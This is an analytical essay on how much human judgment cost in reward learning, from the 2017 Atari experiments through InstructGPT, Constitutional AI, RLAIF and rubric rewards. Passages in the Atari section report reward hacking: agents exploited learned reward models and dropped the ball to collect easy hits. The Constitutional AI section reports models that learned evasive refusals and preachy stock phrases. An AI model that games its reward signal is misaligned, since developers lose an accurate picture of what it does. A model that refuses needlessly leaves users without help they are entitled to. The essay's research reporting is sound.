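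The footnote's estimate covers one successful run, with labor paid at the minimum wage. It leaves out failed runs, the researchers' own time and the hours that contractors spent learning the games or waiting when the server ran out of clips. At $15 an hour the labels would cost $75, three times as much as the computing, and using fewer of them would matter more. The conclusion also depends on each answer taking 3.6 seconds, which holds for a task that an untrained person can judge at a glance.

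The cost per useful judgment was tiny either way. If an output is a 25-step clip, the agent produced 2 million outputs, or about 364 per comparison. At 0.72 cents per label and with r at 0.6, each scored clip cost about 0.003 cents in human time.

### Adding demonstrations

A labeller choosing between two options gives at most one bit of information per comparison. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, noted that a person therefore supplies only a few hundred bits an hour. They first had an expert game tester record about 12 to 84 minutes of play per game, which the agent began by imitating. It then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at a rate of 750 an hour.

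The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They helped most in games where random exploration fails, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. In Qbert, the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with all 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. But demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly and the agent easily outplayed the expert it was trying to imitate.

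Ibarz and colleagues used computer-generated labels for most of these tests. When they hired contractors, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. The 2017 experiments had allowed for people answering at random 10% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 5%, the low end of that range. Random errors at this rate did little harm in most games. Consistent misjudgments did more damage in some of them, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's own score does not do, and the agent became passive.

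Choosing questions by disagreement failed again. It was no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so Ibarz and colleagues abandoned it.

The 2017 experiments also tested whether a finished reward model could train a second agent without new labels. The second agent did not do significantly better than the first in any game, and it did much worse in three, a third of those tested, because it found ways to raise its predicted reward that lowered its real score. During normal training, people see this behavior in the clips and rate it lower. The result is some of the most direct evidence that labels are hard to reuse, since the old feedback could fail even when the second agent had the same design and played the same game.

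How much a label helps also depends on the learning algorithm. Without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 points in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored zero with perfect labels. In BeamRider, a shooting game, they scored 3,000, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 algorithm. They used 6,800 labels, compared with 5,500 in 2017, a difference far too small to explain either result.

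### Fewer questions, or more answers from each

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cut the number of comparisons much further with two changes. Its agent first explores without any feedback, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the first clips people see show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. The agent also keeps all its past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, which lets it learn more from the same labels. The one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 comparisons, where the 2017 team had used 900. This 18-fold drop is only a rough guide, because neither team could score a backflip objectively and both gave the feedback themselves. It also supports the argument about diminishing returns, since the 900 comparisons had taken less than an hour and avoiding them all would have saved at most about $7 at the minimum wage.

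Lee and colleagues found that choosing which questions to ask helped on a difficult walking task but made no difference on two simpler ones. Newer methods use more information about what the system does not yet know. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aim the comparisons at features of the task that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tell the person which features to look at. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when questions were few.

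Choosing clips can also use up the time it is meant to save. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested an older method that computes an informative clip before each round of feedback in a car-racing game. One clip took more than three minutes to compute, and the user had to wait about four hours in all for the best model. When the user instead drove the car in a learned simulator for five minutes, the clips were more varied. The comparisons were no quicker than in 2017. They took 7.1 seconds each on average, and the best model trained on plain comparisons needed 500 of them, or 59 minutes. Those times come mainly from one labeller, although a second was about as fast.

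With real robots, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, went back to showing people complete attempts. A video of a robot laying a table takes a while to watch, so they asked several questions about each pair of attempts, such as which was faster, smoother or more careful. For a task in which the robot puts toast on a plate, 295 pairs yielded 1,477 judgments. Each judgment took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, because the time spent watching was spread over several judgments. Across four tasks, robots trained on these judgments succeeded 75% of the time, against 34% for robots trained on a roughly similar number of overall comparisons. Some of the specific questions were also easier to answer, since people find it hard to say which attempt was better overall when one robot uses its fingers on the toast and the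 other uses the spatula but drops it.

For a task in which the robot folds shorts, Torne and colleagues collected fewer comparisons overall than they needed for an equal match, because the full number would have been "prohibitively costly". Most research on human preferences in robotics generates the answers from a known reward function instead of collecting them from people, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). An hour of labelling is little work for someone who wants one trained robot, but researchers have to compare methods and repeat their runs. Testing four methods on six tasks, with five runs of each, takes 120 runs. If each run needs an hour of fresh labels, the labelling takes three weeks of full-time work.

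## What did a human judgment cost once the method moved to language models?

Soon after the Atari experiments, Christiano tried the same approach on text. By his account, he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype in mid-2017 using LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual design for language models at the time. It did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a full version in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI did not complete one until 2019.

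Language models had become much better in those two years, though labels had not become cheaper. The 2019 team could start from GPT-2, which was already trained to predict the next word on a large collection of web pages. An Atari reward model started from scratch, so the comparisons had to train it to recognise a ball and a paddle as well as to predict which clip people preferred. A reward model built from GPT-2 already captured a good deal of what a sentence meant, so the labels mainly had to train it to predict what people wanted. Christiano did not say why the prototype fell short, so the weakness of the older models is only the most likely explanation.

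### Style was cheap and summaries were not

Ziegler and colleagues first had GPT-2 continue excerpts from books, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. Five thousand labels were enough for both, and more brought no clear benefit. When people compared the model trained on 5,000 labels with one trained on 20,000, they preferred the first 48% of the time for happy text and 47% for descriptive text. For happy text, even 2,500 labels gave good results. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs so few labels because, as earlier researchers had found, a model trained only to predict text can learn to recognise positive and negative sentiment from very few labelled examples.

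The human labels also produced better results than a free substitute. The researchers trained another model on scores from an automatic classifier, itself trained to recognise positive Amazon product reviews. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to this one 77% of the time.

Summaries were much harder. Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 labels for Reddit posts and as many for news articles, and trained what they called "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, while skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text, which can be extracted without any labels, to the trained model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

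Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 out of 30 on each for the untuned model. Their instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so the models had learned part of what the researchers asked for. More labels may not have helped. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though Ziegler and colleagues thought these comparisons were noisy.

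The paper is inconsistent about how reliable the labels were. Its appendix gives agreement between labellers as 38% for happy text and 46% for Reddit summaries, but the main text gives the same two figures for agreement between labellers and researchers. The appendix puts agreement between labellers and researchers at 44% for happy text and 38% for summaries. The appendix is probably right, because it explains the calculation and gives margins of error. If so, labellers judging summaries agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time. The labellers' habit of checking for copied sentences would produce this pattern, although the margins are wide enough that it could be chance.

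Testing the summarisers also took a lot of labour. For each pair of systems, three people judged each of 1,024 texts. The published results cover 11 pairs on each of two sources, which comes to 67,584 judgments, more than the 60,000 labels in the largest training run.

Some of the trouble came from collecting labels while the model trained. The labels had to arrive quickly, and by the time the labelling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, some of their answers might already have shaped the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect labels in large batches in future and train between batches.

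### Two minutes and a trained labeller

Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 and put much more work into each label. They built their own labelling website and gave new labellers paid training that showed them which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller read them without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers track agreement, and the team discussed difficult cases with labellers in a chat room and on video calls.

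The training set contained 64,832 comparisons, which took "thousands of labeler hours" to collect. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes or longer on average. At $15 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost $30,000, or 46 cents a label. This excludes the researchers' own time, which they described as significant.

They usually bought only one label per comparison, and their figures suggest this was a sensible choice. A majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. If labellers' mistakes are independent of the researchers', the value of a label is proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is this rate of agreement. The vote was therefore worth (0.54 / 0.44)², or about 1.5 times as much as one label, but it cost three times as much, so three labels on three different comparisons would have been better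 value. The reward model was also more accurate when the training data included labels that people had been unsure about, and leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement did not help.

The labels produced a much better summariser than in 2019. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a model trained on them, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, the figure was 43%. This evidence that the smaller model was better is indirect, because it comes from comparing each model with the human summaries rather than with the other model. Some of the advantage of human feedback also came from the longer summaries it led models to write, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five points.

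The imitation model was also easier to beat than it sounds, because it was trained on Reddit users' summaries, many of which are poor. A fairer test would have trained it on summaries written by the same careful labellers, which Stiennon and colleagues called "prohibitively expensive".

The method had become far less efficient as measured by how many outputs the reward model scored per label. In a run of 1 million episodes, it scored only about 15 summaries for every label, compared with 400 in the 2019 experiments on style. At 46 cents a label and a reliability of 0.44, each scored summary cost about 7 cents in human time, while a scored Atari clip had cost about 0.003 cents. Each label achieved more only in the sense that the finished model did something people wanted that had not been possible before.

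The labels were also easier to reuse than Christiano had feared. The researchers trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and kept all of them in the training data for every later model. The final reward models were trained only on Reddit summaries, but they also worked on summaries of news articles. The larger one agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news comparisons, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But old labels were not enough. The researchers kept collecting comparisons as their models improved, and the last 17,000 or so all included at least one summary from a newer model.

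### How many labels is a larger model worth?

Stiennon and colleagues measured directly how far a bigger pretrained model could replace labels. They trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. If the two effects simply add up, then

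accuracy ≈ constant + 1.1 × log₂(labels) + 1.8 × log₂(parameters)

To gain 1.8 points from labels alone, a developer would have to double the number of labels 1.8 / 1.1 = 1.64 times, which means collecting 2^1.64, or about 3.1, times as many. Doubling the model therefore gave about the same gain as tripling the labels. Starting from 64,832 comparisons, a 3.1-fold increase would take about 137,000 more, or about 4,600 hours of work at two minutes each.

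By the same formula, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, would add 3.3 points. A model about 3.6 times as large would achieve the same gain with no extra labels.

This is a local slope, measured on one task over an eightfold range of labels. Extending it to a model a hundred times larger would imply that almost no labels are needed, and nothing in the data supports that. Accuracy is also limited because a reward model cannot reliably predict choices on which people disagree. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

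A bigger model also costs money. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took 320 GPU-days, and a larger reward model makes each output more expensive to score. But developers were building larger language models anyway. A team that already had one could turn it into a reward model without paying for pretraining again, but it had to pay people for every new label.

### Timing a comparison

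In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) recorded how long labellers spent on each part of the work. The task was to summarise whole novels, which are too long for a labeller to read for every judgment. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to write a summary.

They avoided this by splitting the work. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. A labeller judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, either a short passage or a group of earlier summaries. One of these tasks took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. In the time labellers spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons,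 they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

Labellers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage from the book and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries, so making one comparison per reading would have taken 4 minutes. They usually made three, which should have reduced the average to 2.3 minutes per comparison. The measured average was 1.8 minutes, perhaps because the three comparisons often involved the same three summaries, so labellers did not have to study each one afresh. When they did involve the same three, the answers together carried at most log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of information instead of 3, because three summaries can be ranked in only six ways.

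An Atari comparison took three to five seconds in 2017. A comparison of summaries took 1.8 minutes, which is 22 to 36 times as long and, at the same wage, 22 to 36 times as expensive. At $15 an hour, it cost 45 cents. Comparisons higher up the tree of summaries were slower still, generally taking 10 to 15 minutes for a set of three, or three to five minutes each.

Writing a summary of a passage still took more than three times as long as comparing summaries, at 6.5 minutes including the reading. Wu and colleagues could also run the test that Stiennon and colleagues had found too expensive, because the same trained labellers wrote summaries and compared them. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. By the measured times, the mixed set took about 1,380 hours of work and the written set about 2,170, so the better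 model needed 36% less human time. With half as much data of each kind, the two methods performed about equally. Comparisons helped most once the model already wrote reasonably well.

Splitting the task made judgments affordable but limited what people could judge. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A labeller who had read only that passage could easily make the same mistake. The finished summaries often read like lists of events. Readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, and on average they rated its summaries well below those written by people.

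### InstructGPT and the ranking of several outputs

The next project covered nearly anything a user might ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. The requests came mainly from OpenAI's customers and included writing stories, answering questions and rewriting text.

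The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It first tested whether applicants ranked outputs as the researchers did and could recognise sensitive material. The contractors wrote answers to some requests, producing about 13,000 training examples, and ranked the models' outputs for 33,207 others. For each request in the second group, they scored four to nine outputs from 1 to 7, answered a list of questions about each output, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked them.

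A labeller who ranks K outputs produces K(K − 1) / 2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore contained between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But most of those comparisons follow from the others, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could provide.

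Because the pairs overlapped, the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together as if they were independent. After a single pass through the data, it had memorised the examples at the expense of general accuracy. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one request together. The number of pairs is therefore a poor way to compare the sizes of datasets, since a few long rankings can produce as many pairs as a large number of separate choices.

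Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a reliability of 0.45 by the formula for two-way choices. This is almost the same as for the Reddit summaries, even though the requests were far more varied. A second group of labellers, who supplied none of the training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The team still had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money.

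The labels had a large effect. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given some examples of how to follow instructions. Existing public data was a poor substitute for the labels. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two large collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and people preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

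Pretraining seems to have extended the effect of the labels to tasks they hardly covered. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. The evidence is a handful of examples, and the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues considered such generalisation important because having people supervise every task a model performs would be too expensive.

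OpenAI also trained only one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and used it for InstructGPT models of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have been more accurate, but it was less stable to train and would have needed much more computing to use. So by 2022 OpenAI had a practical reason not to use the largest reward model it could build, whatever the slope measured in 2020 implied.

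The human-feedback stage took far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Training the largest model to imitate the contractors' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training it with reinforcement learning took 60, while GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640. The two later stages together therefore used about 1.8% as much computing as pretraining, though this figure covers only the final training runs and excludes human labour. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, improving existing models this way was a better use of money than training larger ones.

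### The missing wage

None of these papers states how much the labellers earned. Stiennon and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write only that they paid by the hour. Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels through Scale AI but give neither a wage nor a price. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors, and 17 of the 19 who answered agreed that the pay was fair, but the survey results do not include the rate.

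The labellers' locations make their pay hard to guess. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. In a similar survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Pay for online work can differ several-fold between these countries, so the figure of 45 cents per comparison could be much too high or too low. The timings are much firmer evidence that the price rose. If labellers took 30 times as long as in 2017, their hourly pay would have had to fall by 97% to keep the price of a label the same.

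### Judgments that people had already made for free

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce the need for paid labels. They gave the reward model an extra stage of training on judgments that people had already made online. Users of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites vote for answers they find helpful. Reddit users vote on comments, and Wikipedia editors undo vandalism, which shows that they thought the earlier version better. These sources supplied millions of pairs, each with a better and a worse text.

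The reward model was trained first on ordinary text prediction, then on these free public pairs, and finally on a small set of paid labels for the task at hand. With 500 labelled pairs, training on the public data clearly improved accuracy for models larger than about a billion parameters, but small models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 labelled pairs, large models still gained, though less.

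The way the model learned from the public pairs also mattered. Teaching it to recognise the better text as good and the worse one as bad worked better than teaching it to rank them. This raised later accuracy by about five points with 500 labelled pairs and two points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues had expected ranking to be the best preparation, since that is what a reward model does. They suspect that a model trained to rank learns a detailed scale of quality from Reddit or Stack Exchange, then has to unlearn it when the new task calls for a different one.

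The results are averages over seven tests, and only one, the Reddit summaries, used people's comparisons of the kind of output that RLHF trains on. The others tested common sense and moral judgment. Even so, the results contrast with those from 2018, when free eBay ratings failed as a training signal. Askell and colleagues used free judgments only to prepare the model, then finished training it on labels collected for the task, which could correct some of the errors it had learned from the votes.

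### A million comparisons and closer choices

Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2, a family of chat models it released in 2023. Because labels went out of date as the models changed, it kept buying new ones in weekly batches, using outputs from its newest models. As the models improved, the two outputs in a pair became harder to tell apart, and labellers marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal or unsure. Askell and colleagues had seen early signs of this difficulty in 2021 and suspected that workers would need detailed instructions to distinguish between models much larger than 10 billion parameters.

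Human labels are less reliable when the two outputs are close in quality. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a basic model's summary with one by a Reddit user, but only 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same fine-tuned model. Those rates give reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, so a label on the harder kind of pair was worth about half as much, though it probably took at least as long to make. Better models therefore raise the cost of human judgment, and a larger reward model cannot fully offset the increase, because people themselves are less sure which output is better.

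Developers in 2026 rarely rely on human comparisons alone. They still collect comparisons on a model's recent outputs, but many now use DPO or a related method. AI feedback has replaced many of the judgments that labellers once made. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers also use programs to check whether an answer is right. They still buy human judgments of qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as tone and helpfulness, and use human judgments to test whether the automatic judges agree with people.

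## How far could AI-written judgments replace human ones?

A reward model does most of the judging, but people still have to compare outputs to train it. With AI feedback, people write down what they want, and a language model compares the outputs instead.

### Sixteen principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested how little human input they needed to make an assistant harmless. They started with a model trained on human comparisons only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. They wrote 16 short principles, many of them near-duplicates, and trained a new model in two stages.

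In the first stage, the helpful model corrected its own answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then gave it two fixed instructions, first to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and then to rewrite it. The new answer explained that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers went through these two steps four times per request, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This gave them a reasonably well-behaved starting point.

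In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. A separate feedback model read the conversation, answers (A) and (B), and one principle, such as a request for the answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers calculated the label from the probabilities the feedback model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as its next word. If these were 6% and 2%, the label was 75% for A. Training on these percentages worked much better than rounding them to 0% or 100%. The remaining steps were the same as in ordinary RLHF.

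People still did a lot of the work. They made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, or 43% of all the comparisons used to train the reward model, and wrote 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful responses. They also made about 18,000 comparisons to test the models. But an AI model guided by 16 principles made the 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, replacing human labels.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. The comparison somewhat favored the new model. Anthropic had collected the human labels earlier, from workers who tended to reward evasive refusals, so the model trained on them had learned an outdated goal. In the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. Written principles are easier to update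 than human labels, because a developer that changes its mind can rewrite a sentence and have the model label everything again.

Too much training against the AI labels made the model worse, as it does with human labels. The model became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, but a person had to read the outputs to notice the problem.

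### People and a model label the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels more evenly. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, relabel pairs of responses that people had already compared. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model, and asked people to judge the results.

The labelling model read a description of a good summary, the Reddit post and two candidate summaries. It wrote out its reasoning, then chose "1" or "2". The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the answers, because the order affects the choice. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

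| People's verdict on the trained model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, which is no detectable difference. Human labels had much the same bias towards long answers that model judges are often criticised for. Both kinds of label led to longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered both models' scores by 12 points.

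The AI labels produced equally good models even though they were worse at predicting what people would choose. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted unseen human choices correctly 74% of the time for summaries and 68% for helpful replies, compared with 79% and 76% for those trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues also compared two sets of AI labels made with different prompts. The set that matched people's labels slightly better gave a less accurate reward model, but people preferred the resulting summaries to the other set's 59% of the time. A reward model's accuracy is therefore a weak sign of how good the model trained with it will be, which is another reason to measure cost per result.

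PaLM 2 matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, about as often as people agree with one another. This doesn't show that the model is as reliable as a person, because Lee and colleagues counted only pairs on which the original labeller had been confident, and those are easier. Smaller models did worse, at 74% for the medium version and 63% for the smallest.

They also tried leaving out the reward model and having PaLM 2 rate each new output from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability PaLM 2 gave each one. When both methods used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, people preferred the direct method's summaries to those from the reward-model method 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. This is probably partly because a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, while a general-purpose judge was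 not trained on the old outputs. However, the direct method has to run the large model on every output, instead of using it only to label one batch of pairs.

### Mistakes that repeat

Asking several people about the same pair averages out some of their mistakes. Lee and colleagues tried something similar with one model, sampling 16 lines of reasoning for each pair and averaging the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, and 16 samples did no better than four. The randomness added by sampling may have made the reasoning worse, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, but asking one model 16 times is clearly no substitute for asking 16 people.

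In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a result that supports the same conclusion. They trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and used it to clean up those labels over five rounds with no human help. Its accuracy stayed at about 75%. The labeling mistakes were probably consistent misjudgments that the reward model learned, because training on tens of thousands of labels should have averaged out many random mistakes.

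Adding human labels at random does little to fix this. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together and found no improvement over training on human labels alone.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Xu and colleagues tried to find GPT-4o's labelling mistakes and spend human time only on those. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported GPT-4o's choice. A large score gap in favour of that choice suggests that it fits a pattern in the data and is probably right, while a small or reversed gap suggests a mistake.

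The method flips the most strongly reversed labels automatically, and people label the next pairs on the list. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the GPT-4o labels that look safest, with each human label repeated four times so that the GPT-4o labels don't outweigh them. In the main experiments, the researchers worked on a random quarter of the data and had people label 4% of that quarter in each round. After six or seven rounds, people had labelled 6% or 7% of the full dataset, and the final reward model labelled the rest.

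One task was choosing between an assistant's replies, with 161,000 pairs and about 9,700 targeted human labels. The other was choosing between Reddit summaries, with 93,000 pairs and about 6,500 targeted human labels. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model on each set of labels, then had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare its outputs with those from before the training.

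| Labels used | Assistant replies: wins | Reddit summaries: wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human labels, targeted | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting had failed on Atari, but that method selected clips for which its reward models' predictions were uncertain, while this one selects labels that are probably wrong.

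But the claim that 6% to 7% of the human effort is enough needs a large qualification, because the study collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from public datasets and altered them before running their experiments. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the labels for replies and 20% for summaries. They treated the altered labels as the truth in every experiment. The targeted labels therefore drew on information from the complete human dataset, and the alteration had removed many of the choices that are hard for a reward model to predict. Models trained on the original human labels won only 51.0% and 59.4% of the time, hardly better than models trained on GPT-4o's labels.

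The experiment shows that targeted labels beat the same number of random ones. The real saving is uncertain, partly because people are given the difficult pairs, on which human labels are also less reliable.

The final scores depend on a model's judgment too. Xu and colleagues replaced the usual GPT-4 judge with Claude because GPT-4o had supplied the first labels and models tend to favour outputs in their own style. They also told the judge to value brevity. These precautions were sensible, but human ratings would have been better evidence.

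### A judge built from 4,000 ratings

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) reduced the human contribution to 9,000 examples and used no outside model to create training data. The pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 learned to answer from 5,000 example answers and to judge from 4,000 human ratings. The ratings scored two answers to each of 2,000 prompts from 0 to 10.

The researchers tested the judge on RewardBench, a standard set of questions that each have one better and one worse answer. The pretrained model scored 49% when it saw only a few examples of judging, and training on the 4,000 ratings raised this to 67%. The next improvement needed no human work. Many answers tied when the judge could give only whole-number scores, so the researchers averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a 60% probability of 9 and a 40%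 probability of 8 gives a score of 8.6. This raised accuracy to 85%. Training the judge on 20,000 of its own ratings added another two points, but it still scored only 54% on the hardest chat questions.

The trained model then wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 prompts, the judge picked the best answer to each, and the model trained on those. Over ten rounds, the judge scored 100 million answers. That is 25,000 for every human rating, compared with about 15 for every human label in the Reddit project of 2020.

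GPT-4o gave the finished model an average of 8.22 out of 10, compared with 8.25 for Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had needed millions of human annotations. The judge used in training accounts for only part of that result, because the 5,000 example answers alone had raised the score from 4.00 to 7.94. No people took part in the final evaluation, and Yasunaga and colleagues used another reward model's scores to choose between versions of their method. They also didn't study safety in any depth.

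Computing costs offset some of the saving on human labels. The whole process used 512 specialised processors for about five days, or about 61,000 processor-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per processor-hour, that comes to about $123,000, enough to buy 273,000 human comparisons at 45 cents each.

### Scoring guides and answer keys

A general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" is little help in deciding whether a medical answer has left something out. A scoring guide, or rubric, lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each guide has 7 to 20 items with weights, and a model checks whether the answer satisfies each one. The reward is

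reward = (sum of the weights of the satisfied items) / (sum of all the weights)

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a named mistake counts for 0.9. If a guide has one item of each kind, an answer that satisfies all but the important one scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.76. The judge can also read the whole guide and give a single score, which worked better in the experiments.

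If the guide has one item and a program can check it, the formula gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and programming. The program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against a set of tests. People write the problems, answers and tests in advance, and each check after that costs almost nothing. Length and style do not affect the reward. But, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, the approach is useful only where a verifiable right answer exists. It also rewards a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning as highly as any other correct answer.

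Scoring guides extend this to questions without a single right answer, but somebody has to write them. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of writing guides for about 3,500 medical prompts. They then scored the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against guides that physicians wrote.

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No guide | 23.9% |
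| A reference answer, but no guide | 31.7% |
| A guide written by a model | 32.0% |
| A guide written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A guide written by people | 34.8% |

A model could therefore write guides as useful as human-written ones if it had a good answer to work from. When people supply that answer, they mostly do a different kind of work rather than less of it.

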